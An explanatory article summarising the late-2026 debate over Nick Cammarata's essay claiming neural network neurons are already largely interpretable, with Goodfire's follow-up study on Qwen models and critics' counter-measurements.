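In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition. That evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars and so seemed to represent two unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI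 models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable when researchers first studied them. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that responded to unrelated things. If this is right, the original architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting the neurons, and longer training or stronger weight decay may not have been the most useful fix.

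For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

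The choice of standard can change whether longer training seems to make a neuron less clean. Cammarata reports that neurons expand into related meanings as they train. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Jermyn and colleagues used a strict test that requires one feature to account for over 99.9% of a neuron's response. This neuron would probably have become less clean under that test, but by Cammarata's standard it still has one main function.

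Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda, who led the study that decoded the modular-addition network, also disputes the essay's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

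Goodfire followed the essay in November with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those MLPs to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one far more important than the rest. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

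inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the 92.2% figure leaves out an MLP that processes every token. With that MLP included, Goodfire's method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Whether larger models count as cleaner therefore depends on whether cleanliness is measured by the share of neurons they use or the number.

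Much of this disagreement comes from using different measures. A model can have readable neurons and still use too many of them for anyone to follow a complete computation. Its neurons can also be readable while the directions in its residual stream overlap, as Liu and colleagues found for token directions in the unembedding. A modern model may need little cleanup before someone can identify what a particular neuron responds to. But the gap between Arora's 100,000 connections and the nine in Gao's string-closing circuit is still large for anyone tracing how a behavior works from input to output, even allowing for the simpler task and smaller model.
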